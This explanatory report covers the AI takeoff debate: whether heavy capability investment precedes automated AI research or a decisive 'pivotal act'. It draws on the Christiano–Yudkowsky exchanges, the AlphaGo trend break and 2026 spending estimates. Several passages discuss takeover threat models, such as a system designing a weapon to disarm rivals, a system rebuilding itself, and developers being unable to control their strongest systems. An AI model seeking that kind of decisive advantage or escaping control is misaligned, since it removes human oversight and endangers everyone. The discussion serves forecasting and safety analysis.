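# Will heavy investment in AI capability come before AI can automate AI research or act decisively?

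## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Forecasters disagree about whether heavy investment in artificial intelligence (AI) will come before an AI system can act decisively, meaning that it can do something that by itself changes who controls events. Heavy investment here means putting a great deal of money, computing power and skilled labour into making AI systems more capable, and in particular into getting them to do AI research. Some forecasters expect this investment to come first. Among those who disagree, some expect a small or poorly funded project to build a decisive system before the big spenders do, while others expect the last steps to be abrupt regardless of spending.

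The literature uses several key terms loosely. In this report, *capability investment* means the money, computing power and skilled labour that go into making AI systems more capable. It excludes the cost of serving existing systems to customers, so a data centre counts while it trains a new model but not while it answers users' questions. *AI research* is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, including experiments, training runs, data and software. It becomes *automated AI research* when AI systems do it with little or no human labour, and is partially automated when they do only a share of it. Forecasters care about automation because it could start *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems make AI better and each improvement speeds the next.

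A *decisive capability* is one that by itself changes who controls events. Fully automated AI research is one candidate. Another is the ability to carry out a *pivotal act*, a single action, made possible by very capable AI, that lastingly changes the world's strategic situation. For example, an AI system might design a weapon that lets one group disarm every rival. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal act in much the same way, and argues that many people and institutions could change the world's course together, through many acts, at less risk.

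*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as humans to being far more useful. People call it fast or slow depending on its length. These labels mislead newcomers, because most people in this debate who expect a "slow" takeoff mean one that lasts a few years.

### The debate from 2008 to 2021

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued on a shared blog about what would happen once machines could improve themselves. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve so quickly that it would outgrow everything around it, which he called going "FOOM". Hanson expected a whole economy of machines to grow fast together. Vinding, who sides with Hanson, writes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that they mainly disagreed about whether growth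 would be centralised or distributed. The question about investment is part of that dispute, because an economy of machines growing together more or less presupposes a large industry, while a single system that outgrows the world doesn't need one around it.

Ten years later the argument moved to the period before very powerful AI exists. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do) before anybody builds AGI. He argued that this version would already transform the world, with almost as much economic growth and military capability as AGI would bring. Under his proposed test, takeoff is slow if world output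 doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% he took as normal. The four years must end first because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year stretch in which it at least doubles.

That argument already depended on effort, though nobody had yet treated it as a separate point. When he announced the essay, Christiano went through the reasons people had given him for expecting a fast takeoff. One was that nobody would be trying to build AGI, which he did not believe. Another was that chimpanzees have brains much like human brains but far less power over the world than humans do. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will work directly on making AI useful.

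Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this in an online chat on September 14, 2021, in which Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later retrospective, describes the gradualist side as expecting both investment and capabilities to ramp up continuously. Yudkowsky mostly attacked the capabilities half, but his account also puts the large investment after a breakthrough. He said that a slightly worse AI may well come first but may turn out not to matter, because it was not the system whose exciting result led a boardroom to "go all in and invest $100M" on scaling.

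He also expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the end, partly because regulators and institutions would keep weaker AI systems from being much use. That is a serious objection to Christiano's test, but it mostly doesn't affect the claim about investment. Companies can invest heavily in better AI systems for years while the rest of the economy hardly adopts them, as long as investors expect a return later.

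In a second conversation, on September 20 and 21, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined them. Christiano argued that AI could improve suddenly at the board game Go because so few people had been putting resources into it. If Yudkowsky expected a similar jump to a decisive advantage, Christiano said, he had to assume that people would not be working on that problem, and not only that somebody would have a cleverer idea. Yudkowsky described their difference as whether AGI resembles an innovation or a performance measure for an entire large industry. Christiano accepted this description and replied that innovations usually start small, with small effects, and become more like industries as they grow. He saw this happening in deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

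### Two predictions in one view

The claim in its present form comes from a reader's comment on the published transcript of that second conversation. Another reader had compared Christiano's reasoning to the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that economists fitted to past data and that broke down in the 1973–75 recession. The commenter replied that the *continuous view* does not expect every straight-line trend to continue, and split that view into two predictions.

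The steadiness prediction is that when many people work hard to improve some measure, it will grow relatively continuously, as long as the effort also stays on trend. The effort prediction is that people will put a lot of work into making AI systems intelligent and powerful, and into automating AI research, before any AI system can carry out a pivotal act. The commenter said explicitly that the two predictions rest on entirely different grounds.

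The commenter's steadiness prediction is narrower than a general trust in trend lines because it depends on effort. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr defends the broader trust on its record, because people who watch AI closely tend to find that the lines are more accurate than their own guesses. Continuous progress can still be very steep. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a very steep cliff that only looks like a step from a distance. Why effort should produce steadiness is a separate question, and the effort prediction could be true even if effort does not produce steadiness.

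In the replies, another reader offered to bet on a sudden jump in the lifespan that researchers can achieve in mice, on the theory that the major diseases of ageing share one cause. The commenter thought a single solution unlikely, but also asked whether anybody was really putting much effort into ageing in mice. If almost nobody was, a jump would be much less surprising. Similarly, if people do not invest heavily in AI beforehand, the steadiness prediction does not apply to how AI will arrive, so the continuous view depends on the effort prediction.

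The commenter gave three grounds for it. The most direct is what AI researchers were already trying to do, which can be observed without any theory of intelligence. In the conversation, Cotra had noted, for example, that Google used machine learning to divide work among its own AI chips, and that programmers had begun to use Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, for routine jobs. But what people are attempting does not show how much they will spend on it, or for how long.

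The claim also rested on AI not seeming anywhere near able to execute a pivotal act in late 2021, which left time for effort to accumulate. Of the reasons for the claim, this one has weakened most, because AI has advanced since then. It also assumes that observers can judge how far away that ability is, which Yudkowsky denied. In a comment under the same transcript, he wrote that he would not be surprised if the final phase began in 2022 and was over by 2024, since the warning signs might be obvious only in retrospect. That did not happen, but he had offered the dates to express his ignorance, so it counts only a little against him.

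The last argument is historical. Most industries with large economic effects seem to have had cruder predecessors that people were already using. The commenter attributed this argument to Christiano and found it intuitive. It supports the claim about investment only if the crude version is useful or promising enough to attract money. On that point, Yudkowsky argued in his reply to *Takeoff speeds* that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology but have far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern.

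### What counts as substantial, and as decisive

The phrase "a lot of effort" is too vague to test. Its loosest reading is large total spending on capability, but even then the claim needs to include when the money is spent as well as how much. In the second conversation, Christiano said progress could go faster than he expected if human investment rose steeply right around the end, from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years. Total spending would then be large but would come too late to make the approach gradual. A sensible threshold is therefore the point at which spending is so large that nobody can quickly multiply it again.

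A stricter reading counts only spending aimed at automating AI research. An industry could spend enormous sums on better chatbots and image generators while very few of its staff tried to build a system that does research, so total spending would overstate the effort to automate it. The two kinds of spending are hard to separate in practice, because a coding assistant that a company sells to ordinary programmers also speeds up its own AI engineers.

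The claim can also be read as requiring broad competition. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, took years and, in Christiano's estimate, tens of billions of dollars. It would meet any requirement for total spending, and the money went directly toward the decisive capability. But it was essentially one project, with no rival close enough to demonstrate a cruder bomb first, so it would fail this requirement. This reading should matter most to those who take Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, because his picture depends on many parties growing together.

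For the claim to be useful as a warning, the investment must also go into the line of work that produces the decisive system. Kwa, replying to a forecast that a single new architecture (the basic design of an AI model) would lead to an AI takeover within a year, distinguished whether well-resourced technologies improve in jumps from whether technologies of a different lineage displace them. If the decisive system descends from a line of work that had no funding, heavy spending elsewhere will still have come first, but nobody could have used it to predict the system. Whether a small group could build such a system is a separate question.

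The comment's deadline for heavy investment is a pivotal act. The obvious alternative is full automation of AI research. In Christiano's sketch of the transition, AI output doubles every year until AI takes over the research, after which doublings take six months, then three. On that path, a pivotal act comes perhaps a few doublings after full automation, so the comment's deadline gives investors more time and makes the claim easier to satisfy. But the pivotal act could also come first, since an AI system might make some overwhelming weapon possible while people were still doing most AI research.

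Automated research also appears on both sides of the claim, as something people invest in and as a candidate for the decisive capability. If the deadline is full automation, the claim risks being trivial, because developers who automate research by trying to must have put in some effort first. The only open questions are then how much effort and how early. Partial automation becomes the important evidence, since it shows that people are investing before research is fully automated.

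The pivotal-act deadline has the opposite problem. Once AI systems do the research, their labour starts to look like skilled labour, so one company could accumulate a huge amount of "effort" in the weeks between automation and a pivotal act. In one scenario Yudkowsky described in the September 14 exchange, a system begins to rebuild itself, and its developers get excited and only then put in ten times the computing power. He warned against treating that scenario as the linchpin of his view, but it is a good test case. Counted naively, it would confirm the claim, even though it involves none of the long preparation that the claim's supporters have in mind. Whichever deadline one uses, a fair count includes only what people committed before full automation.

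The claim also needs a length of time for "before", because investors can respond to a warning that lasts years but can do little with one that lasts an afternoon. All three participants could agree that an AI able to run through self-improvement in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought years would separate the two systems, while Yudkowsky would not grant that the gap was clearly more than two years.

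The strict version of the claim is that several competing developers will spend heavily on automating AI research for years before any of them succeeds. The loose version is only that the world will have spent a great deal on AI before somebody uses it for a pivotal act. If a lone government programme with a vast budget succeeded first, that would refute only the strict version. If a team with a few million dollars built a decisive system in a field that investors had ignored, that would refute both.

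## Why would heavy investment beforehand make AI progress smoother?

The timing of investment matters mainly because the prediction of steady progress applies only to fields where people are already working hard. In a neglected field, a newcomer with a moderate budget can quickly put in many times all past effort and collect the easy gains at once. Nobody can do that in a field where rivals already spend as much as they can, and somebody has probably found most of the easy gains there already.

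In his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that it is easier to improve things people have spent little on than things they have spent a lot on. He also expected people to spend "a boatload of money" on all the relevant technologies, until the supply of skilled labour set the limit. In Yudkowsky's accurate restatement, progress may be smooth when plotted against spending and still jump when plotted against time, because spending itself jumped. If everybody in a competitive industry already spends what they can afford, spending can't jump, so progress shouldn't either.

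### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, say performance rises by one point each time the total amount ever spent on a field doubles. If a small field has received $1 million in its whole history and a rich company then spends $64 million on it, the total becomes 65 times what it was. Since log₂ 65 is about 6, performance rises by about six points almost at once.

If the field has already spent $100 billion, though, the same $64 million adds only about a thousandth of a point. To gain six points, the company would have to spend $6.4 trillion, which no company has. Even a newcomer with $10 billion would gain only about 0.14 points. If total effort had been doubling every two years, 0.14 points would be roughly three months of ordinary progress, and six points would be twelve years. People in this debate use *discontinuity* to mean an advance worth many years of progress at the earlier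 rate.

Progress can still jump after heavy investment if spending rises sharply. Suppose a field has spent $300 billion so far and is spending $100 billion a year, so that the next year adds about 0.4 points. If spending rises to $1 trillion that year, it adds about 2.1 points instead, about five times as much. Christiano accepted this limit on his argument, and said that his view moves closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

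It is unclear how much spending would rule out such leaps. Christiano usually talked about trillions. Yudkowsky thought hundreds of billions might be enough, since it is already hard to get ahead of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead at that level of spending would be hard, though possible. In 2021 he guessed that AI research cost about $10 billion a year and research on computer hardware about $100 billion. By those figures, somebody could still have multiplied AI research spending tenfold, and his argument depended on this no longer being possible by the time AI became decisive.

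The example also assumes that rivals know most of what the leader knows. Yudkowsky pointed out that TSMC has an advantage its competitors lack, as Intel did before it, even though those competitors invest billions. Such a lead can last for years without any jump in spending.

He also described an AI system that doesn't work until its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano replied that this happens constantly to individual projects but not to the best system in a field, because the leading teams have already used the easy tricks. In his view, then, a team that starts late can improve abruptly by catching up, but this isn't evidence that the leaders will improve abruptly too.

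Heavy spending also doesn't prevent progress from slowing. One reader of the later transcript noted that lulls are easier to produce than spurts, since investors only have to stop increasing their spending. A spurt requires money that nobody has in a saturated field.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

The real example that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about most was the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend that should have embarrassed believers in smooth progress. Christiano thought the break was smaller than Yudkowsky supposed, and that his own view could explain it.

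Go players measure differences in strength in *stones*, the extra pieces a weaker player places at the start to make a game even. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2012 the best programs had reached the fourth or fifth amateur *dan*, the rank of a strong amateur. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger, about as much as expected from the trend. Christiano attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play.

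A later DeepMind system, which Christiano called AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He thought extra computing power explained about three of those stones, and he initially estimated the lead at five or six years.

Yudkowsky worried that someone had found, in hindsight, a unit that made the result seem predictable, and he asked what progress in chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that the trend graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He added that his stones stood for fixed differences in Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Yudkowsky accepted this.

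But when Christiano redid the calculation in Elo, the gap grew. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted some years for hardware, and more because DeepMind had rated its programs partly by playing them against each other, which exaggerates differences at the top. That left seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on ten, conceding that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". So Yudkowsky was right that the trend broke.

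Christiano attributed AlphaGo's break from the trend in Go to the lack of earlier investment. Individual programmers had set the state of the art until a large laboratory took over. The first AlphaGo involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt, and the versions that beat the best humans used far more computing power. Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo broke the trend even though little in it was new compared with existing AI technology.

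Neither man said how much anybody had spent on Go programs, before AlphaGo or on it, so their exchange can't show that effort accounts for the whole jump. The rule from the worked example gives a rough estimate of the effort needed. If total effort on Go programs had been doubling every two years, ten extra years of progress would need five extra doublings, or about 32 times the past effort. That is believable for a team that Yudkowsky put at about 15 people, using Google's chips and competing mostly with small outfits. If effort had been doubling every year, the same jump would need about 1,000 times the past effort, which is much less believable. Christiano admitted he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games, and called his account closer to a prediction than an explanation after the fact.

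Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it much harder than on Go. Yudkowsky did not remember anyone saying that chess progress rose above its trend when DeepMind's methods arrived, though he guessed that a graph would show some jump. He also noted that DeepMind had been trying to build a simpler and more general chess program, not the strongest possible one. Christiano had yearly records of chess programs, but they ended too early to show the full effect of neural networks. The limited evidence from chess mildly favours the view that heavy earlier effort makes progress smoother.

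In a comment under the second transcript, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed. Another reader found that on March 8, 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open put the chance at 65%, a figure that had been fairly stable since early February. The forecasting site Metaculus put it at 64%. Yudkowsky had used the episode as an example of superforecasters failing, but on these numbers they correctly favored AlphaGo.

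The surprise had come earlier. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one *dan* a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, which was roughly eight years too late. Readers also saw signs of surprise in a Metaculus question when DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui in January 2016. But that question asked only about 2016, so it couldn't show that forecasters had thought a win was far off, and by then they also knew that Google and Facebook were investing heavily in Go.

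This pattern fits Christiano's view fairly well. Bostrom's trend line failed because effort departed from its own past trend, and people who knew about the new effort made better predictions. The accuracy of a trend line therefore also depends on how well the forecaster knows who is about to start spending.

### Would the money really come early?

None of this is reassuring if heavy spending on AI begins only at the end. Christiano gave an economic argument that it would begin earlier. If someone can raise a sum X to train an AI system able to take over the world, then six months before, someone else could almost certainly have profited by raising half of X to train a system able to transform the world but not take it over. The owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Christiano made the same argument about military power, since a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller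 but still large advantage and used it to take what the later developer had.

The same argument applies to earlier dates. If X is $100 billion, somebody should have spent $50 billion six months before, $25 billion a year before, and so on, back to about $100 million five years before. If every step holds, investment rises over several years instead of in a single leap. But the early steps are weaker than the late ones, because a system that costs a thousandth as much may be worth far less than a thousandth as much.

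Yudkowsky's main reply was that the argument assumes there are no thresholds. It works if a developer who spends a tenth as much on training gets machines roughly a tenth as good. He thought that some abilities appear all at once, and his example was human evolution. *Homo erectus* was only slightly worse than the humans who came later, but it didn't have a slightly worse version of modern civilisation. He also thought that returns might begin to compound past some point, so that a system just above that point would be worth far more than one just below it. The most discussed case of this is AI speeding up AI research.

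He added that the military version assumes developers can control the most powerful systems they can build. Otherwise, the rival with the slightly worse system couldn't safely use it to take anything. The military version also assumes that no future laboratory will have as large a lead as DeepMind had in 2021.

Even so, Yudkowsky granted part of the argument. He could imagine a developer making a lot of money by selling a superhuman translator for six months. This didn't change his mind, since he thought everyone would still die afterwards. But the concession is important to the question of what comes first, because a threshold near the end would not reduce the profits from weaker systems before it. The threshold therefore leaves the effort prediction largely intact. It counts against the steadiness prediction, because a field could attract heavy investment for years and still contain a jump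 that no amount of money would smooth out.

Yudkowsky's doubts about foresight are a more direct objection to the effort prediction. In September 2021, world markets were dipping over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier. If financial markets, with their many participants and low barriers to entry, react late to public news, he saw no reason to trust a handful of firms to invest in AI well ahead of time. Christiano replied, without drawing a conclusion, that the market had fallen 1.5% from Friday's close to Tuesday's open, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the wider swings close to Evergrande, and that 2% was more or less noise.

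The example is weak evidence, because a market can be slow to price one company's collapse and still invest heavily in a technology that visibly earns more each year. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that Christiano's argument has to rule out anyone spending $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. In the worked example, that would be a gain of about three and a half doublings at once. Yudkowsky thought history was full of such openings, but Christiano's argument needs them to be rare wherever the prize is very large.

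### Sputnik and mouse lifespan

Readers of the second transcript tried the rule on two cases from outside AI. The reader who had brought up the Phillips curve proposed Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in October 1957. He described it as a sudden jump in how far a country could deliver a payload such as a nuclear bomb. Both superpowers were working hard to extend that range, so this looked like the kind of jump that heavy effort should prevent.

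Another reader replied that the size of the jump depends on the measure. Altitude was probably continuous, since a nuclear test about a month earlier had launched, or vaporised, a manhole cover. The R-7, the rocket that carried Sputnik, was also the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and it flew much farther than the German V-2 of some 15 years before. He couldn't easily find rocket ranges for the years in between, so nobody established how much of that gain came at once. But the military purpose was to drop a bomb on a distant country by whatever means, and the R-7's range was only about double that of a Second World War bomber.

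He also noted that long range mattered so much because the United States and the Soviet Union are on different continents. If they had been as close as England and France, rockets would have become just as strategically important much sooner. So a measure may rise fairly steadily while its consequences arrive suddenly, at a point set here by geography, and heavy investment doesn't remove that kind of jump.

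The commenter who had formulated the claim about effort partly conceded. He said that when we know of a critical threshold, as with reaching orbit or with nuclear weapons, we can and should predict a discontinuity there, however much people are spending. But he thought such thresholds were rare and that AI had none, and he suspected that whether AI has one was the biggest difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The claim about effort is then a default for cases where nobody knows of a specific threshold, and the remaining disagreement is about whether anybody knows of one for AI.

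The second case was the predicted jump in mouse lifespan, which its proposer chose as a parallel to AI. He expected that finding the core of intelligence would transform AI much as fixing the shared cause of ageing would transform medicine. The commenter instead expected a series of treatments, each acting on that cause in a different way and adding some lifespan, so that lifespan would rise more smoothly.

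They came close to betting. The commenter could imagine staking $100 against the other reader's $300 that no jump would come, provided that they could agree on a measure and that people really were putting in a lot of effort. That bet makes sense for anybody who thinks the chance of smooth progress is above one in four. The other reader declined because he already put the chance of a jump at about 75%, and the commenter didn't want to offer him better odds because he knew far more about ageing. This tests the rule only weakly, since the jump hasn't been observed and the field may be neglected, but it does show that a supporter of the rule readily deferred to somebody with detailed knowledge.

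### What the effort has to be aimed at

Effort makes progress steady only in what people are trying to improve. Christiano's answer about chimpanzees relies on this, since evolution can change a species very fast in traits it isn't selecting for. Features of a technology can also change very fast if nobody has been working on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When its chief executive remembers, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company could make that jump only if it had ignored profit for years, and AI companies do not ignore profit.

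The comparison assumes that people know what to aim at. A participant in the discussion under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* questioned whether humans would optimise for the right thing. Somebody objected that it seemed "kind of wild" to expect more discontinuities the dumber human researchers are. The reply was that Christiano had blamed evolution's jumps on the ways in which evolution is dumb, and that AGI might arrive discontinuously because humans are dumb in certain ways too. The worked example suggests that this is plausible. If a whole field overlooks the same approach, total spending can be enormous while spending on that approach is close to zero, and the first team to notice it is like the rich company in the small field.

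Yudkowsky said much the same about AlphaGo. Companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but hardly anybody was building a system like AlphaGo. Christiano answered that spending on software in general had never been a reason to expect slow progress at Go. Both points are fair, and together they show a weakness in the rule, which is that it depends on how someone defines the field. After any jump, a defender of the rule can define the field narrowly around the new method and claim that it was uncrowded.

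When a reader raised this objection, Christiano replied that it applies equally to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If unexpected methods often caused abrupt progress towards well-funded goals, the history of those goals would show it, and he believed that their progress had been mostly gradual. His reply answers the objection only if the goal is fixed in advance, such as "strength at Go" or "cost of solar power".

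Spending on AI counts as prior investment only to the extent that it improves whichever ability would be decisive. Christiano thought most of the spending would do so, because a technique was unlikely to help with general problem solving without also helping with everything else people do with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff". Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could well be a strange prototype, separate from a trillion dollars' worth of AI research.

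## How much is being spent on making AI more capable?

Companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year on data centres, chips and other equipment for AI. The research and training that make AI systems more capable cost much less, probably between $100 billion and $150 billion a year. Only research and training count as capability investment, so judging the effort prediction requires the smaller figure. Nobody publishes it, so it has to be estimated.

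### What the headline figures include

The largest published totals are for capital spending, which is money that companies pay up front for buildings and equipment they will use for years. ClawdBytes (2026) gives an annual rate approaching $1 trillion for 2026, in a summary of an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending and computing power.

Four American companies account for most of this spending: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. According to a Financial Times count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205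 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the biggest data-centre builders spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter and close to the $155.1 billion Epoch had projected in February. Four quarters at that rate would come to about $620 billion, so the companies would have to spend more in later quarters to meet their plans for the year.

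Capital spending overstates capability investment, partly because of timing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. During a building boom, a year's capital spending therefore far exceeds the value of the computing used that year. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning such a centre. Some of the money also goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

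The more important reason is that most of the finished machines are used for something other than making AI more capable. Epoch AI found that the companies building the most capable models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. These companies also use part of their share to answer customers' questions.

Adding up companies' spending can also count the same machines twice. Amazon builds data centres and rents them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so the same computers appear as capital spending in Amazon's accounts and as a running expense in Anthropic's.

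Announced contracts differ even more from actual spending. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it published its accounts in 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the computing contracts in the filing at roughly $800 billion, spread over 2026 to 2036. That is about 90 times the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

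Parts of the $800 billion are upper limits or estimates, and Anthropic can leave some of the deals. For example, it can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That deal is worth up to $120.5 billion. The minimum payments that Tom's Hardware lists add up to about $511 billion, close to the $518 billion of planned obligations in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

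### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research

*Research compute* is the computing power that developers use for experiments and training rather than to serve users. In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion. Longterm Wiki's summary of the estimate gives about another $2 billion for serving users.

OpenAI spent about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 10%, on final training runs, the ones that produced its released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments with larger models, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. The often-quoted cost of "training a model" usually covers only the final run, so it understates capability investment about as much as capital spending overstates it.

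Epoch AI's description of its method says it took the totals from press reports, mostly in The Information, because it did not have OpenAI's accounts. It made its own estimate of what the final runs would have cost at cloud prices. It counted models that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It left out the trial runs that prepare for a final run, so a broader definition of training would raise the 10% figure somewhat.

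Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

According to its filing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or two thirds of the total, for training, research and the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff. This figure is a little too broad as a measure of spending on capability, because some of the staff use has nothing to do with research.

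A year earlier, the same calculation gave at least $1.20 billion, so Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3 times. The share of its computing bill that went to serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though revenue rose fourteenfold. A shortage of chips may explain part of this, since Anthropic says its customers wanted more computing than it had.

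Spending has risen further since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on AI finances. That is more than it spent in the first half of the year, and it compares with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI has no public filing, but Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the company had committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The table below gives total computing costs, including the cost of serving users. The 2025 figure for OpenAI is a third of its 2026 commitment. The 2024 figure for Anthropic is a third of its 2025 spending, which Reuters described as a threefold increase over 2024.

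| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | about $7 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | about $17 billion | $7.33 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (committed) | about $29 billion, if the fourth quarter matches the third |

Anthropic's filing offers a check on spending estimates based on press reports. Before it appeared, Epoch AI had used The Information's reporting to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending. Its estimate for computing was $6.8 billion, about 7% below the $7.33 billion in the filing. Its estimate for total expenses was further off, at $9.7 billion against $12.65 billion, though the press figure left out some accounting costs such as depreciation.

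OpenAI's numbers also pass a rough check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, which fits a computing bill of about $17 billion.

### People, and an estimate for the whole industry

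Salaries are harder to measure than computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but those totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. They ask the companies to publish a breakdown, because no outsider has a reliable count of researchers. They also cite an earlier estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training a model. At Anthropic in 2025, everything other than computing came to 42% of operating expenses, so research salaries must have been a smaller share.

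OpenAI and Anthropic together will spend about $80 billion on computing in 2026. If two thirds of that is for research, as at Anthropic, a rough estimate of their spending on research compute is a little over $50 billion for the year.

Epoch AI tracks five leading developers. If the other three together spend about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and divide it in the same proportions, the five spend around $100 billion before salaries. If salaries are still a third of the total, the total is around $150 billion. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the other three developers are part of larger companies or report little.

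### How fast the effort is growing

Dollars are an imperfect measure of effort because the price of computing falls. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by separating growth in research spending into growth in prices and growth in the amount of research effort. They then calculate the growth of effort, *g*, as a weighted average:

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + *s*₃*g*₃

The three inputs are human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI systems that do research. Each *g* on the right is the growth rate of one input, and each *s* is that input's share of research spending.

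Nobody outside the companies knows how research effort divides between human researchers and computing for experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been growing about threefold a year, so they assume that total research effort also triples each year, whatever the shares. They have almost no data on computing for AI researchers, which they treat as still a small share. However, they note OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, with the extra growth coming from AI's own work on research.

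Other measures have grown similarly fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4–5 times a year since 2010 in the computing power used to train notable models, though there is little evidence for models after 2024. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year. ClawdBytes puts growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending at only about 70% a year, so each dollar of it seems to add nearly twice as much AI computing as a year before. This is partly because chips have improved, and probably also because companies are shifting their budgets towards AI.

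### The 2021 figures beside today's

The table below compares Christiano's September 2021 guesses about research spending with today's figures. He also gave a much lower figure, perhaps $1 billion a year, for the particular technologies he thought relevant to very capable AI. He expected "something more like trillions" before the decisive period.

He was speaking of annual spending, but a moment later he said that a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions in *cumulative* research. The cumulative prediction is easier to meet.

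The warning sign that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view also mixed cumulative and annual spending. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, the $100 billion starting point was all the research spending there had "ever" been, so the leap is larger than a tenfold increase from one year to the next.

| Christiano in September 2021 | Nearest figure for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research costs about $10 billion a year | About $100–150 billion (rough estimate) | Ten to fifteen times higher |
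| Hardware research costs about $100 billion a year | No comparable figure; capital spending buys hardware and mostly doesn't pay for designing it | Unscored |
| Spending reaches trillions a year | Nearly $1 trillion in capital spending (ClawdBytes); $100–150 billion in research | Close on capital spending, far off on research |
| The industry has invested trillions in total | Over $1.1 trillion in capital spending by four companies in 2025 and 2026, if they carry out their plans | Partly met on capital spending, unmet on research |
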